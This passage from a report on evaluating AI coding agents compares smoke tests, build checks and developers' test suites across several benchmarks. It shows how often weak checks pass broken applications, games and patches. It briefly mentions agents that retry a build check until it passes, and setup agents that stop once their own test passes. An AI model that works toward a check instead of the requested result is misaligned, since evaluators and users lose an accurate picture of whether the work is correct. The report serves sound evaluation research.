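| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

The best suites miss almost half the faults, although nearly all their tests are valid. The agents seem to understand the specifications, since the programs they write pass most of the reference tests. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the working program as well as the specification hardly changed its mutation score (38.1%, compared with 37.7% for the specification alone).

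Many suites are too small. Sol wrote about 80% fewer tests than the reference suites contain. For example, the code search tool ast-grep should accept several files at once, but one mutant ignores every file after the first. Sol missed this fault because it tested the command with only one file. Opus found it by testing with two.

Other tests run the right command but barely check the result. One program can generate a script that lets users of the Elvish shell complete commands with the Tab key. A mutant produces a script for a different shell, Zsh, instead. Opus's test was only slightly stronger than a smoke test. It requested the Elvish script but checked only that the output was long and mentioned some commands, so the mutant passed.

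Even so, smoke tests would almost certainly do far worse on this benchmark. Egashira and colleagues discarded any mutant that more than 20% of the unrelated reference tests detected. A program that crashes at start would fail nearly all of those tests, so the benchmark contains almost none of the faults that smoke tests catch best. A few mutants crash, but only with a particular option. For example, one mutant of the screen animation program cmatrix stops when the user requests bold characters. A smoke test would have to try that option to detect the fault.

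The mutation scores are probably too optimistic for repositories without tests, because such repositories rarely have specifications as detailed as those used in the study. Egashira and colleagues derived their specifications from the reference tests, then refined them until agents could work from them. When GPT-5.6 Sol wrote tests from the developers' own documents instead, on 30 applications with extensive documentation, its mutation score fell from 25.5% to 4.0% and its share of valid tests fell from 86.7% to 75.4%.

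The second drop matters as much as the first, because an evaluator can't require an agent's code to pass every test if a quarter of the tests fail on a correct program. An evaluator who has a correct version can run the tests on it and remove those that fail, as TestSuiteBench does. But if the agent is adding a new feature, there may be no correct version. This filtering also relies on the existing program being right, and Egashira and colleagues acknowledge that their reference tests inherit its bugs.

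Qi and colleagues gave agents the narrower task of writing the test for one described behaviour without seeing the code behind it. Codex with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash produced a passing test in 82.8% of cases, but only 33.8% of its tests both passed and detected every mutant that the developers' test detects. The researchers point out that a test in this format can pass even if the code for every step is empty.

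Its passing tests detected 91% of those mutants on average, much higher than the scores on TestSuiteBench. But the developers' tests detected about 72% of the same mutants without any assertions, so much of the 91% may come from crashes. TestSuiteBench's mutants are much harder to detect through crashes alone, which could explain part of the difference.

### Applications that start but don't work

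When researchers have agents build whole applications, they often score both whether the application starts and whether it does what the user asked for. Comparing the two scores shows how much a start-up check would miss.

Kniazev, Kravchenko and colleagues (2025), in *app.build*, had agents create web applications from 30 written requests. An automatic check recorded whether each application started. Another looked for placeholders, applications that start but only display a page such as "Under Construction". The published percentages convert to these counts:

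| Model | Applications | Started | Also not a placeholder | Failures that started |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90 | 39 | 27 | 12 of 63 (19%) |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 90 | 78 | 63 | 15 of 27 (56%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30 | 29 | 26 | 3 of 4 (75%) |

The last column is the start-up check's false pass rate, assuming the placeholder check is correct. The rate is higher for stronger models because the weakest model's applications mostly failed to start. Claude had only four failures, so its figure is very uncertain, but the trend is in the same direction as with HerAgent's own checks in environment setup.

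Ruling out placeholders is still a low standard. When people tried 30 applications from the Claude version, 27 started, two of them with problems. They judged 22 viable, meaning that they started and broadly matched the request. Only nine passed every check, which included creating and editing records and clicking through the controls. The same system therefore scores 90%, 73% or 30%, depending on the standard used.

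Kniazev and colleagues also switched off the server-code tests that their system runs while building an application. The share of viable applications rose from 73.3% to 80.0%, but the share that passed the check for viewing and editing records fell from 90% to 60%. The samples are small, since that check applied to only 19 applications in the original version, but they show how a light measure can improve while the software gets worse.

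Switching off the browser tests had a better effect, raising both viability (to 90.0%) and average quality. These tests had rejected working applications because they looked for a particular element name or checked the page before its data had loaded. Kniazev and colleagues recommend keeping smoke tests and server tests, and using browser tests only for the most important tasks. This is sensible for building software, but it doesn't make the smoke test a good final score.

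*OpenHarmony Bench* (2026), from Huawei and labs at Beihang and Fudan universities, uses an even weaker check, whether the project builds. The researchers ran an agent called DevEco Code with eight models on 153 tasks, three times each. The tasks involved adding features to existing mobile applications or fixing bugs in them. Between 94.8% and 100% of the projects built afterward, but only 48.4% to 58.4% of the tasks passed the tests on an emulated phone.

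With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, every project built but only 52.1% of the tasks succeeded, so the build check missed every failure. Across all eight models, it missed 90% to 100% of failures. It was also a poor way to rank the models, since GLM-5.2 completed the most tasks but came seventh of eight on builds.

The agent could see the build errors and had up to five attempts to fix them. Before these fixes, only 59% to 88% of the projects built. A check that the agent can keep retrying soon stops distinguishing good work from bad, as with setup agents that stop when their own test passes.

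The benchmark also includes a negative control, a submission that changes nothing, which completes none of the 153 tasks. It would pass a build check on every task, because each one starts from a project that already builds. Any smoke test of changes to working software has the same problem unless the test runs the new feature.

Newly written programs don't have this problem, because there is nothing to start until the agent writes it. *GameASG-Bench* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to write 47 browser games. Its basic checks cover whether a game starts and provides the functions that the tests need. Between 85% and 100% of these checks passed, but only 15% to 55% of the games met all the core requirements. GPT-5.6 Sol's games passed every basic check, yet 26 of the 47 failed overall. Some may have failed for minor reasons, since the strict score also requires certain patterns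 in the source code.

*Diner Dasher*, a restaurant game by GPT-6 Astra, had a more serious failure. The player serves customers by dragging items with a mouse or a finger. The game started and passed its basic checks, but real drags had no effect, so nobody could serve a customer.

A more demanding smoke test can record errors while the program is in use. *AppForge* (2025) runs a fuzz test on Android applications, sending them large amounts of random or unusual input, and counts crashes. In *EvoWeb*, Nukrai, Alon and colleagues (2026) recorded errors while a browser agent tested 32 web applications. Each coding agent had to build an application and extend it through nine further requests.

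Across the 14 models, build errors affected at most 3.1% of a model's requests, while runtime errors affected between 0.5% and 36.6%. Runtime errors also correlated more strongly with the models' overall grades, with a rank correlation of −0.72 compared with −0.52 for build errors. Running a program is therefore a better guide to its quality than building it, but it can still mislead. GPT 5.6 Terra had the second-lowest rate of runtime errors, 1.2%, but ranked only tenth overall. Qwen3.8 had runtime errors on 15.4% of requests and got a slightly higher grade than Terra.

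Nukrai and colleagues also classified the failed tests of four models. Build and runtime errors caused 14% to 17% of the failures for three of them, but only 2.2% for Claude Fable 5, the best model in the study. Its failures were mostly missing data or controls, wrong values and incorrect styling, so a smoke test that caught every build or runtime error would still have missed nearly 98% of them.

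### Developers' suites also accept wrong code

Test suites are imperfect too, so one could argue that an evaluator who trusts them has little reason to reject smoke tests. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran stronger tests on 11,041 patches that had passed the developers' tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from Python projects. The patches came from 30 leading agents. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 patches, or 19.8%, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

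In one of the issues, the web framework Django had to pass a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The developers' test used only a text password. The stronger test used other kinds of value, such as a number, and exposed 25 patches that did not convert them to text.

The 19.8% depends on the new tests being right, and a language model wrote them. In a manual check, Yu and colleagues found that the tests for 53 of the 500 issues required details of the original fix that a correct patch didn't need, and they corrected those tests. Leaving out those 53 issues reduces the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15.2%. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) summarises earlier studies that found lower rates. In one, 12.75% of the patches were wrong but passed the tests. In another, 7.8% of the passing patches were wrong.

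A false pass rate is the share of wrong patches that pass the tests. These percentages use a different denominator, but we can estimate the rate from Yu and colleagues' counts. Thirty agents attempted 500 issues each, and 3,959 of the 15,000 attempts failed the developers' original tests. The stronger tests rejected another 2,184 that had passed. If all of these attempts were wrong, the developers' tests passed 2,184 of 6,143 wrong attempts, or 36%. Using the lower count of 1,683 instead of 2,184 gives 30%.

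That is worse than most users of the benchmark probably assume, but much better than the 90% to 100% for build checks on OpenHarmony Bench. The tasks differ, so this comparison is rough. A clearer comparison uses an agent that does nothing, which scores zero on SWE-bench because each issue has at least one test that fails until somebody fixes the problem, but would score close to 100% on a smoke test because these projects already run.

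The two kinds of test also miss different faults. Yu and colleagues classified 100 of the patches that only the stronger tests rejected: 47% had logic errors, and 35% were incomplete fixes that handled the main case but not unusual ones. All 100 had satisfied the developers' assertions about the issue. A smoke test can pass code that gets even the main case wrong, as tempconv does without its "+ 32".

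Developers' suites also sometimes reject correct patches. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) looks for tests in similar benchmarks that check for something the task description never mentioned. When the researchers relaxed such a requirement and graded the old patches again, some of the rejected ones passed. Smoke tests mostly avoid this problem because they require so little. An evaluator might therefore use one to look for crashes in a patch that failed the suite, but a clean run wouldn't show that the patch was correct.

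Yu and colleagues' findings also suggest that checking the code's results more carefully improves a weak suite much more than running more of the code. Their initial extra tests exposed at least one wrong patch on 190 of the 500 issues. Adding tests to run more of the relevant code raised that number only to 198. They then wrote plausible but wrong patches and added tests to tell them apart from the correct fix, which raised it to 251.
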